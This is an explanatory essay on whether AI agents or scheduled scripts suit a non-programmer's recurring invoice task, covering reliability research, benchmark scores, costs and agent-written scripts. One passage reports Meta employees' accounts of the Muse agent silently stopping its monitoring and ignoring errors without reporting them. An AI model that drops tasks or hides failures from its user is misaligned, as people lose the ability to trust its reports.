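The design barrier is hardly lower than before, because it doesn't depend on notation. If Ana has never thought about refunds, writing in English helps her no more than writing in Visual Basic would. An agent may even make the gap easier to miss, because it can turn an incomplete request into a plausible spreadsheet, whereas a beginner who doesn't know what to write next in a program has to stop and think.

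Ko, Myers and Aung also noticed that learners often got past one barrier by making a wrong assumption, which then caused trouble at another. Ana might wrongly assume that the agent checks her spam folder, then face an understanding barrier weeks later when an invoice is missing. She can ask the agent to explain what happened in plain words, which is easier than reading an error message, but the accuracy of the explanation depends on the record of the run.

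OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* suggests running the task once in an ordinary chat and correcting the result until it looks right before scheduling it. Ana would then see at once if the agent put the supplier's name in the wrong column. But a trial run only tests the mail in the inbox that day. If that mail doesn't include a refund, she still won't know what the agent does with one.

### Showing the task instead of describing it

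Programming by demonstration is attractive because many people can do a task more easily than they can describe it. In *Why Programming by Demonstration Systems Fail* (2009), Tessa Lau asked why hardly anyone used it.

Lau had worked on three such systems: SMARTedit for repetitive text editing, Sheepdog for technical support, and CoScripter for websites. In Lau's account, the main obstacles lay in how people used the systems rather than in the learning methods. A system that had learned the wrong thing often failed without a clear sign. It was hard to correct because the user could not point to the faulty step and might have to demonstrate everything again. People also distrusted a learned program they could not read, and some did not want to hand over a whole task when they needed help with only part of it. Teaching the system took effort at the start, and users had to believe the time saved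 later would be worth it.

Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) revived the idea with language models in *ALLOY*. Their Chrome extension, Alloy, records clicks, typing and page visits while the user does a task in the normal way. One model infers the user's goal and preferences from this record, another groups the actions into stages, and a third combines the two into a diagram of subtasks. Each box in the diagram holds a written instruction, which a separate browser agent carries out. To reuse the workflow, the user types what should change, such as a different phone model, and Alloy replaces the details of the original demonstration.

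Several of these features address Lau's complaints. The user can read the diagram, correct one box without starting over, or demonstrate a single step again. Because each agent works on a subtask instead of replaying exact clicks, the workflow should break less often than a CoScripter script when a website changes.

Li and colleagues tested Alloy with 12 people aged 20 to 24, 11 of whom had used web agents before. The three tasks were writing social media posts about a trip, planning a weekend away, and gathering news about US visa rules. Each person did one task with Alloy, one by building a workflow by hand in the same editor, and one by instructing a single agent in writing. A task counted as a success if the participant was satisfied with the first attempt.

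| Task | Demonstration with Alloy | Written prompt | Workflow built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Visa news | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All tasks | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

These counts don't support the claim in Alloy's summary that it beat both alternatives at capturing what users wanted. Building a workflow by hand did slightly better than Alloy overall, and Alloy's lead over written prompts came entirely from the social media posts, the easiest task. On the two harder tasks, prompts succeeded 6 times out of 8 and Alloy 5 times. With so few people, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

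The case for Alloy rests more on how people felt about it. On the two harder tasks, participants rated their overall experience at 6.13 out of 7 with Alloy and 4.00 with written prompts, and they found Alloy less mentally demanding. All 12 adapted their demonstrated workflow to a similar task within two attempts. One participant liked that a demonstration includes personal judgments that a prompt might leave out. However, only 2 of the 12 noticed the diagram changing while they worked, so making the diagram easy to read doesn't ensure that people will look at it in time.

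The bigger problem for Ana is that Alloy's workflows have no conditions, loops or recovery from errors. Entering invoices needs a loop, because the number of invoices varies each morning, and it also needs conditions. Ana can only demonstrate the cases she has in front of her. If she shows Alloy two normal invoices, the demonstration doesn't cover refunds, and neither did her sentence.

### Dijkstra's objection to programming in English

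In the short 1978 essay *On the Foolishness of "Natural Language Programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming machines in English. He wrote that vague communication makes more work for both the person and the machine, since the machine has to infer the meaning and the person has to find out what it inferred. Supporters had assumed that the total amount of work was fixed, so a machine that accepted English would take over some of the person's share.

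Dijkstra regarded formal notation as a privilege rather than a burden. A formal text has to follow a few simple rules, and those rules exclude many kinds of nonsense before anyone acts on it. Ordinary language has no such safeguard, and it is easy to use partly because it lets people say things whose faults are not obvious. Dijkstra also argued that mathematics advanced slowly while people wrote it out in words and quickly once they adopted symbols. At the end of the note, he suspected that machines programmable in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use.

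People have now built them, so the first half of that suspicion no longer counts for much. The argument about precision still holds, but cron shows its limits. `0 9 * 1 5` is a valid formal expression, yet it doesn't mean what its writer intended. Formal notation protects only people who can read it, so "every weekday at nine" is safer for everyone else.

The best reply in favor of agents is that Ana's sentence doesn't have to contain everything. A human assistant given a brief instruction asks about what is unclear and works out the rest from the situation. Agents can do some of this. Claude may ask multiple-choice questions before it schedules a task, and then shows the finished instructions for approval. An agent can also look at the existing spreadsheet, see that every amount is in dollars, and use dollars too.

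This reply is much stronger for an errand than for a standing instruction, because during an errand the user is there to answer questions. With a scheduled task, Ana answers questions mainly on the day she sets it up, before the awkward invoices have arrived. If the agent has a question when it runs at 07:00 on a later morning, it must either guess or wait. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* advises people not to schedule important or sensitive tasks, partly because a user who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake. That advice would arguably rule out scheduling work on a business's invoices.

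### What the invoice request leaves open

Ana's request sounds complete, and most people would understand it. Ordinary bookkeeping still produces cases that it doesn't cover:

- A supplier sends a credit note for $60, meaning that it owes Ana money or will take the sum off her bill. It looks much like an invoice. If her print shop's bill is $240, she now owes $180, but entering the credit note as another amount to pay gives $300. A script makes this mistake if the document passes its tests. A language model will probably recognize a credit note, but it still has to choose between a negative amount, a separate list and leaving it out.
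- A supplier sends the same invoice twice, the second time as a reminder. Ana could then pay it twice. The agent might compare the new document with the sheet, but she asked only for supplier, amount and due date. Two separate deliveries on the same day, at the same price, would look like duplicates. Telling them apart takes the invoice number, which her request never mentioned.
- A bill arrives for £200. The agent could enter 200, which understates the debt if the sheet is in dollars, or it could convert the amount. Conversion raises a further question, because the exchange rate on the day of the invoice will differ from the rate on the day Ana pays.
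- Ana paid an invoice last week, and it is due tomorrow. Nothing in the spreadsheet shows the payment, so the agent warns her anyway. It might find a receipt in her inbox, but if she paid through her bank's website, there may be nothing for it to find. After enough false alarms, she may stop reading the warnings.

The agent could work out how to treat credit notes by looking at how Ana entered earlier ones, if there are any. It could settle the currency by asking her on the first day. But however intelligent the agent is, it can't know about a payment that left no trace in anything it can read. Ana has to record that payment somewhere, for example in a new "Paid" column.

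A version of her request that covers all four might read:

> Every weekday at 07:00, go through all mail since the last completed run. Save each invoice and add a row with its number, supplier, amount, currency and due date. Skip any invoice whose supplier and number are already in the sheet. Enter credit notes as negative amounts. Don't convert currencies. Then list every invoice that is overdue or due within three days, unless I have marked it as paid. If a document doesn't fit these rules, leave it out of the sheet and tell me.

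It is more than twice as long as the original, and it still leaves out what the agent may not do, such as write to a supplier. Dijkstra was right that someone has to supply the precision. But Ana can write every line from what she knows about invoices, without knowing how to program. The last line matters most, because it gives the agent something to do with the cases she hasn't thought of.

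## What happens during a run: fixed steps or new decisions each time

A script carries out its rules the same way every morning, while an agent works out how to follow Ana's instruction again on each run. That helps when a supplier changes something, but the agent's results can also vary when nothing has changed.

### Two mornings

On Monday, the print shop's invoice has its usual layout, with "Total: $240.00" on one line and "Due date: April 1" on another. The script finds both with its patterns, adds a row and finishes within seconds. The agent adds the same row, but it calls the language model four times, once for each of three tools and once for the closing message.

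On Tuesday, the print shop sends a bill from new invoicing software. The bill now says "Pay by" instead of "Due date" and has two totals, "Total before tax: $240.00" and, below it, "Total to pay: $259.20".

The script's pattern for the date finds nothing. If the programmer planned for this, the script stops with an error message, which cron emails to Ana, and any invoices further down the list have to wait. If not, the script may leave the due date blank and carry on, so that invoice never sets off a warning. The error in the amount is harder to notice. The pattern takes the first number after the word "Total", so the script enters $240.00 and Ana pays $19.20 too little.

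The agent doesn't rely on a fixed pattern, so it reads "Total to pay" and enters $259.20. The date is harder, because the new software prints it as 04/08, which could mean April 8 or August 4. The bill also shows its issue date, 03/25, and since there is no 25th month, the month must come first. A good model will probably notice that. If the bill were issued on 03/04, the issue date wouldn't settle the order, and the agent would have to guess or ask. If it wrongly guessed August, Ana's warning would come almost four months late, and the error would be harder to notice than a blank cell.

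Tests suggest that agents tolerate changes of format. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks with and without renamed fields and changed date formats. In a separate test, the researchers made tools fail at random. Most models did about as well in both tests as they did under normal conditions. Agents that work by looking at the screen seem a little more sensitive. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, made cosmetic changes to the screen, and the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 70.2% to 67.5%.

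### Why the same request can give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Suppose an invoice is dated April, and the model gives "April" a probability of 97% and "August" 3%. In about three of 100 runs on that invoice, the agent would put the wrong month in the spreadsheet.

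Developers can make the software always choose the most probable token by setting a value called the temperature to zero, but results still vary. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends partly on how many other customers' requests the server is handling at that moment. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one is chosen. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small change early in a run can change the rest of it.

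Removing the randomness doesn't reliably help. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it from three smaller models and ran each task three times. The share of tasks solved on all three attempts rose for two of the models but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. An agent without randomness can still choose a bad approach, and it then tends to repeat that choice on every run.

The material an agent works on changes too. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research, shopping and planning tasks on the live web and checked their claims against the pages they cited. When the same finished work was checked again 30 days later, its average score had dropped from 69.0% to 61.4%, because prices and availability had changed. Agents that did the tasks from scratch after 30 days showed no such decline. Ana's invoices don't change after they arrive, but her inbox,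 her spreadsheet and the agent's memory are different every morning.

The model behind an agent can also change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists three versions of Fable released in quick succession. Between 5.1 and 5.2, the score on a test of office workflows rose from 31.4% to 51.4%, but a better average doesn't guarantee that every task that used to work still does. Fable also passes many requests about biology or cybersecurity to less capable models as a safety measure, so in principle one model could process an electricity bill and another an invoice for laboratory supplies. Updates can also break a script by changing software it relies on, but the script's instructions stay the same until someone edits them.

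### How small error rates add up

Suppose a run takes ten steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a failure at one step has no effect on the others. The run succeeds only if all ten steps do, and the probability of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.99^10 = 0.904

So 9.6% of runs fail, or about 24 of the 250 that Ana's agent makes in a year of weekdays.

| Success rate of each step | Failed runs out of 250, with 10 steps | Failed runs out of 250, with 20 steps |
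|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 160 |
| 99% | 24 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 99.99% | 0.25 | 0.5 |

An agent whose steps are each 99% reliable would look fine at first. It has a 37% chance of running for ten weekdays without a failure and a 5% chance of running for thirty, by which time Ana may have stopped checking.

### Errors with a common cause, and errors that the agent corrects

Real errors are not independent, because they often share a cause. If the agent opens the wrong attachment, the amount and the due date are both wrong. This has little effect on how often the whole run succeeds. A run of ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time will succeed between 90% of the time (if no two steps ever fail in the same run) and 99% of the time (if they always fail together).

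Which runs fail matters much more than how many. *PreAct* (2026) reports four tasks, including turning on a phone's Wi-Fi and setting its screen to full brightness, that failed on all five attempts with both Claude and Gemini. The problem was how the agent software handled those screens, so retrying or switching models didn't help. If a fault like that affected only one supplier, Ana could work around it by entering that supplier's bills by hand. If the same number of mistakes occurred at random, she would have to check everything. The worst case is a lasting fault in something every run needs. For example, if the agent's access to her mailbox expires, every run fails until she renews it.

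The multiplication also holds only if a failed step stays failed. An agent often has a chance to repair one, because it reads the result of each action before choosing the next. If it notices and repairs half of its failed steps, the effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and failed runs drop from 24 a year to 12. If it repairs nine out of ten, two or three runs a year fail.

The agent has to notice the failure first, though. An error message from the spreadsheet is hard to miss, but a plausible wrong date produces no message. In one test, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry up to five times after a failed attempt. Kimi 2.5's score rose from 50.8% to 62.3% when it was told only that it had failed, and to 72.7% when a simulated user also explained what was missing. That user had access to the test's marking scheme, which nobody has when Ana's agent runs at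 07:00.

Repeating a step can also do damage. If the spreadsheet adds an invoice but its confirmation gets lost, a second attempt adds the invoice again. Scripts carry the same risk, but only where the programmer has written in a retry.

### The chance of succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure that does, pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

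C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of c. With nine successes in ten attempts, pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%, and pass^10 is zero. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits a programmer who can test ten versions of a program and keep the one that works. For Ana, nine good mornings don't cancel a bad one.

In τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends up exactly right and the customer gets the necessary information. In 2024, the model GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts in the shop, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 25% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard and every failure independent, that 25% would have been about 2% (0.61^8). The actual result was much higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks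 nearly every time and others hardly ever.

The same pattern appears in Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests of computer use. An agent running GPT-5 attempted each task ten times. It solved about 36% of the tasks every time, about 42% only some of the time, and about 22% never. If Ana follows OpenAI's advice to try a task once before scheduling it, and the trial goes well, she still can't tell whether the agent will complete it every time or only sometimes.

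Clearer instructions help an agent succeed more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the requests to state exactly what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Ana's longer instruction should have a similar effect if her rules cover the points on which the agent would otherwise vary.

Ana's agent also never repeats exactly the same task, since the invoices are new each day. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) is closer to her situation because it measures whether an agent can handle ten different cases of one recurring task. The agents worked on ServiceNow, which companies use to manage internal requests. The chance of getting all ten cases right was 69.4% for ordering from a catalog and 55.0% for creating forms. It was zero in every category where the agent had to read or calculate a value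 shown on the screen. That may be because these agents typed commands instead of looking at the screen, but Ana's task also mainly involves reading values.

### Scores on everyday tasks in 2026

The best current agents complete roughly half of the tasks in the newest tests of everyday work. EverydayBench, a test from November by Huang and colleagues, has 77 tasks, such as finding a backpack for under $75 and choosing a flat to rent. Work passes if it scores at least 85% overall and has no seriously deficient part. Two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, tied for the best result at 54.5%. Across 23 combinations of agent and model, 32.3% of runs passed. The most common fault, even among the best agents, was in the research, often a claim that the cited page didn't fully support. The researchers discarded and reran attempts that crashed or timed out, so the scores leave out a kind of failure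 that an unattended agent can't avoid.

*WebArena-Pro* (2026), also from November, reports a tie for the best overall score, 62.3%, between agents running GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The strongest agents did best on communication tasks, scoring up to 81.8%, while the best score on business operations was 57.1%. The communication score is mildly encouraging for the half of Ana's task that takes place in her inbox.

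The closest match to her task is probably AutomationBench, in which agents must follow written business rules while moving data between applications. *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes an independent edition with 657 tasks in simulated applications, including Gmail and Google Sheets. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) introduced the test in April, when the best models scored below 10%. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% and Fable 5.2 had reached 51.4%, according to Anthropic, so the scores in this section may soon be out of date. Many of the tasks are harder than Ana's because they include misleading records and require the agent to learn how each application works.

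Some headline scores are much higher because they include partial credit. OSWorld 2.0 consists of 108 long desktop tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). Steel.dev, which collects such results, notes that Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but completed only 41.7% of the tasks in full. Fable 5.2 has since scored 89.3% with partial credit on the next version of the test. For Ana, partial credit would mean a row with the right supplier and amount but no due date. That would save her some typing, but she would get no warning.

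Agents can fail on real websites for reasons that have little to do with the model's intelligence. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on purchases, bookings and applications across 144 live sites, blocking the final submission so that nobody received a false order. The best model in April, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 33.3% of tasks. Newer models would surely do better, but some of the failures came from systems that websites use to keep out automated visitors, which a more capable model doesn't remove.

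The software around the model matters as well. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on errands in a simulated world of shops, clinics and landlords, running each errand three times. OpenClaw completed 42% and Fo completed 71%. The gap is weak evidence, because the researchers work for the company that sells Fo, designed the test themselves and gave OpenClaw fewer tools. Plain models given the same tools as Fo and a one-sentence instruction completed 50% to 64%, which is a more useful comparison.

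### Consistency apart from accuracy

An agent can become more accurate without becoming much more predictable. Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from accuracy by running each task five times and scoring how far the results agreed. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, a task's consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it succeeds all five times or fails all five times, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

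Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability here also covers robustness and how well an agent judges its own chances of success. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to tackle a task. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. That should rarely affect a scheduled task, which uses the same saved text every time, but it gives Ana a reason to retest after editing even one line.

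The study used only two sets of tasks, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are already a generation old. The gap also can't last indefinitely, because an agent that gets everything right is perfectly consistent. Progress was faster on τ-bench, where tasks follow set rules, than on open-ended research questions, and entering invoices is more like the τ-bench tasks.

Businesses that depend on agents can measure all this before they start. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable result beforehand and repeating test runs, with more runs where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences. Ana could do this on a small scale by running her agent five times on copies of the same week's mail and comparing the five spreadsheets. She should check any cell that differs, though the comparison won't reveal a mistake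 that appears in all five.

### Watching for tickets

A program can easily watch a web page by loading it, comparing it with the last version, waiting and repeating. For an agent, this can be harder than a complicated errand because it has to repeat the same step for hours. In September 2026, Reuters reporter Paul described internal posts by Meta employees who had tested Muse. One had asked it to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, ignored other errors without reporting them, and sometimes switched the monitoring off "for no apparent reason". Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, kept getting logged out, at times more than once within a few minutes.

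Another employee had found Muse very useful for organizing a three-week honeymoon. These are a few people's experiences from around the launch, too few to establish a failure rate, and Meta may have fixed the faults since. Still, they fit the general difference between the two kinds of run. Cron starts a job every minute as long as the line is in the crontab and the computer is on, although the ticket site may block a script too.

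### What a run costs

Each run of Ana's script might keep her computer busy for ten seconds and draw ten extra watts. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 250 runs a year would cost about a seventh of a cent. Paying a programmer $60 for one hour to repair the patterns for the print shop's new layout would cost tens of thousands of times as much.

Agent developers pay for models by the token, and the text a model writes (output) has a higher price per token than the text it reads (input). This example assumes that Ana's agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and stored notes, that each tool adds 2,000 tokens of results, and that the model writes 1,000 tokens over the whole run. The model rereads everything at each of its four calls, so the input comes to 10,000 + 12,000 + 14,000 + 16,000 = 52,000 tokens.

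By comparison, OpenClaw checks every half hour, or 48 times a day. If each check takes one call with 10,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, a day of checks uses 480,000 input tokens and 9,600 output tokens, even if nothing happens. The table shows what both cases cost at the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One invoice run | 250 invoice runs | Half-hourly checks for 30 days |
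|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.006 | $1 | $2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.11 | $29 | $32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.23 | $57 | $63 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.46 | $114 | $127 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.57 | $143 | $158 |

A month of checks costs slightly more than a year of invoices. The choice of model affects cost even more, since Haiku costs one-fortieth as much as Opus. Haiku is cheap enough to run the checks and call a stronger model only when something comes up.

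Providers also charge less for text that a model has read recently, which they keep in a cache. This suits agents because, as TechSpot points out, they send the same material repeatedly. With caching, the invoice run on Opus would cost about 11 cents instead of 23. The cheaper kind of cache lasts only five minutes, so it expires before the next half-hourly check.

These calculations assume that the agent gets its data through connectors. Using websites costs far more, because the model may have to look at dozens of pages and screenshots, and each one adds tokens. In ClawBench, the average task took between 1.2 and 5.8 million tokens and cost between $0.11 and $7.51, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most expensive and had the best results. Including its failed attempts, it cost about $22.50 per completed task, compared with $2.60 for GLM-5, which completed 24.2% of tasks.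 If Ana had to log in to her suppliers' websites to download each bill, her agent could cost more than a dollar a day instead of a few cents.

Long tasks on a screen are also slow. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation based on OSWorld 2.0, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that started at 07:00 and took 40 minutes might not finish before Ana sat down to work.

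Most people never see a bill for tokens, because they use a free version or pay a flat fee. Muse has a free tier and plans at $20 and $100 a month. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority and that the paid plans help cover the computing costs of heavy users.

A company that charges a flat fee has to limit use. The five hourly tasks allowed on ChatGPT Plus add up to 3,600 runs in 30 days. If each run used as many tokens as one of the half-hourly checks, the total would be $396 at GPT-6 Astra's list price, while the subscription costs $20 a month. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and it may use cheaper models for scheduled tasks, but the gap may explain why it doesn't offer checks every minute. Ana's one run each weekday is well within the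 limits. If she subscribed to Plus only for her invoices, she would pay $240 a year, more than the tokens would cost on any model in the table.

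## Having an agent write a script

An agent can write the script that Ana can't write herself. It only has to do this once, and cron can run the script from then on, so the agent doesn't have to work out her task anew every morning.

In *Compiled AI*, Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that many office routines take intelligence to design but not to carry out. They tested the idea on 400 requests in which software had to choose the right function and fill in its inputs. A model used 9,600 tokens to generate code, which then completed 96% of the requests without using the model again. After about 17 requests, this became cheaper than sending each one to a model.

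### From a description to a scheduled script

Ana already has a description in the longer version of her request, which covers credit notes, duplicates, foreign currencies and paid bills. She adds the locations of her folder and spreadsheet, plus two or three old invoices from each regular supplier so that the model can write patterns to match the wording those suppliers use. The agent then writes perhaps 200 lines of code, runs them, and fixes any reported errors until the script finishes without one.

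That shows only that the script runs. To check its results, Ana can use last month's invoices, which she already entered by hand. If there were 30, she gives the agent 20 and keeps back 10, since a script may work on the examples the agent saw and fail on others. She has the script enter all 30 in an empty spreadsheet and compares the rows with her own. Then she runs it again on the same mail, which should add no rows. If no supplier sent a credit note last month, she includes a made-up one in the test.

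None of this requires reading code. Trooskens and colleagues check every generated program for security holes and for mistakes in the form of the code, then run it in isolation to see whether it finishes, before making a similar comparison with known answers. Ana can ask her agent to do these extra checks too, though she would have to trust its report of the results.

Scheduling a script takes one line in the crontab, which the agent can also write. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) points out that the setup is more work, because the script needs the right programming language, any add-ons it relies on, and a computer configured to run it. An agent can set all this up on Ana's laptop, but the script may stop working when she buys a new one.

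Eventually a supplier changes its layout and the patterns fail. The script should then skip that invoice, process the rest, and report the problem in Ana's morning message. She gives the message and the new invoice to the agent, which corrects the pattern. A wrong number, such as the print shop's total before tax, is worse than a missing one because the script doesn't report an error. To help catch this, Ana can ask the agent to add a warning whenever an invoice has more than one total.

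After each repair she should repeat the whole test, because a change can fix one thing and break another. In Seehorn and colleagues' study of blind and low-vision toolmakers, one participant asked Copilot to speed up a tool that spotted cars accurately but slowly. Copilot switched to a faster, less versatile vision model, and the accuracy "got really bad".

### Calling a model only for unfamiliar invoices

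Most of Ana's invoices come from regular suppliers who rarely change their layouts. A script can read those with patterns and call a model only when the patterns don't work. In outline, it looks like this:

```
for each new invoice:
    save it to the folder
    read it with the supplier's patterns
    if anything is missing:
        ask a model for supplier, amount and due date
    if the details pass the checks:
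        add a row to the spreadsheet
    otherwise:
        report the invoice to Ana
compare every due date with today's date and warn Ana
```

The model receives the text of one invoice and returns three values. The checks might require that the amount appears in the invoice and that the due date falls after the issue date. Everything else is ordinary code, so the script compares due dates every morning, whatever the model returns. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) sets out this kind of design, in which the program provides the guarantees instead of relying on the model for them.

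Trooskens and colleagues tested a mixed design on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of companies, using text from poor scans. A fixed program controlled the process and called Claude Opus 4.5 to extract the details. It got 80.0% of key fields, such as the invoice number, date and total, exactly right, about the same as when the model handled each invoice directly. The fixed program didn't stop the model from misreading invoices. Ana's PDFs are cleaner and newer models would probably do better, but an error in one key field out of five is a good reason to keep the checks.

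A business can also start with an agent and gradually turn its work into fixed steps. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft Azure that does this for faults in a cloud network. An agent investigates each new kind of fault while the system records its actions. After at least ten successful runs, if at least 90% of them followed the same sequence of actions, the steps become fixed and the model only interprets or classifies. After at least 50 more successful runs, ordinary code can replace the model if the model's classifications have been at least 99% consistent and a person has reviewed the code. A task that runs once each weekday would need at least 12 weeks to reach that point.

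Over eight months, the share of runs that needed no model rose from zero to about 45%, and the agent's cost per incident fell by more than 70%. The system can also switch back to a model when fixed code fails. After an update changed the format of a command's output, a model read the new format until a series of clean runs allowed fixed code to take over again. A model should likewise read the print shop's new layout until fixed code can handle it. However, Malik's figures come from a single company, without a controlled comparison, and Ana has nobody to review the code.

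### Automations built from observed work

Many people never describe their routines to a computer because doing so takes time. Two OpenAI features start from the user's actions instead of a description. OpenAI released the first, Record & Replay, to business customers on June 18, 2026 (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Business*, 2026). The user performs a task once on a Mac, such as filing an expense, and Codex writes a skill with the steps, the inputs that will vary and a way to check the result. Like Alloy's workflows, the skill doesn't replay exact clicks. Older macro recorders did, and they broke when a window moved slightly (Vaughan, *Record and Replay*, 2026).

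Unlike a script, however, a skill of this kind requires a model to make decisions on every run, because Codex uses the skill as context for the task, according to OpenAI's *Record & Replay*. A skill can also include code, according to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*. If Ana's skill included a tested script, the agent could run that instead of working out the steps itself.

The other feature, Computer History, arrived in August 2026 and doesn't need a separate recording for each task. Once the user turns it on, it logs clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, and ChatGPT turns the log into a timeline of the day's work. ChatGPT may then suggest turning repeated work into a skill or an automation, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*. The suggestions appear beside some timeline entries, IT Brief New Zealand reports.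 In MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, the reviewer got correct answers about the day's work after a few hours of use, but it was too early to judge how well the feature made skills.

A suggestion like this might help Ana notice that she copies figures from PDFs every morning, but it can't show why she skipped a particular invoice, because her clicks don't record her reasons. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) finds that handwritten example skills have more rules for checking results and recovering from errors than skills derived from recordings. *Work2Skill* (2026) tries to add such rules by telling the model that writes the skill to include completion checks and ways to recover.

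Other research systems get closer to a real script. *AutoRPA* (2026) uses a model to turn several agent runs of the same kind of task into reusable code. *Syll* (2026), an open-source program for personal automation, stores demonstrations as skills but uses the narrowest method that can finish a task, which may be a plain command.

### Non-programmers who build software with AI

The five people who made camera tools with Copilot were unusually well prepared. Two were doctoral students in computer science and informatics, and the others were a software engineer, an accessibility engineer and an instructor in assistive technology. All five also co-wrote the study. Their projects included tools to read a kitchen scale, sort junk mail, interpret hand gestures and check chess moves. They tended to start with practical needs and try more playful ideas later.

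Participants got stuck for three main reasons. Some tools needed abilities the system lacked, such as remembering a starting photo to guide someone walking in a straight line. Sometimes the underlying AI model wasn't good enough, as when a Braille-reading tool made up a translation. The hardest failures to spot came from conflicting instructions. One participant wanted a tool to describe where food was on a plate by positions on a clock face, but a system rule written for navigation allowed only the upper half of the clock, although the tool's documentation still listed clock positions as a feature.

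No single way of asking worked best. The software engineer succeeded with long, structured requests, while another participant got better results from a short request followed by short corrections. A third participant thought people unused to programming would have more trouble when a tool kept failing after several corrections.

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) supports that worry. It surveyed 162 people who "vibe code", meaning they describe software to an AI and judge the result mainly by running it. The survey compared non-developers, novices and professionals, who each made up a third of the sample. Of the non-developers, 51.9% had made small scripts or automations like Ana's.

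All three groups found the code useful but often flawed. About 45% of professionals always checked the code before using it, and the only people who never checked were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing a fault because they couldn't understand the code.

When the researchers accounted for how much people used AI tools and how much they coded without them, being a non-developer no longer predicted these habits. People who coded more without AI checked more often. That suggests practice matters more than job title, but 46.3% of non-developers never coded without AI. The answers are self-reported, and the line between the groups is unclear. Of 96 people whose answers the researchers could compare over four weeks, 25 put themselves in a different group the second time.

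Accounts that people choose to publish are more positive, probably because people write about an app they built in an afternoon more readily than about one they gave up on. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviewed blogs, forums and similar sources, and 64% of the experiences there involved instant success, while 11% ended in breakdown or abandonment. In the survey, all three groups were typically neutral on the statement that everything often "just works".

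*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a person who succeeded with more effort. During an online course in Google's AI tools, they wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google AI Studio build it, then tested it and corrected its bugs without expert help. The specification and the AI's replies were in Romanian, so the method doesn't depend on English. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) concluded that non-professionals would probably struggle to produce complex software this way. But models have improved a great deal since then, and Ana's script is not complex.

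### Security flaws in generated code

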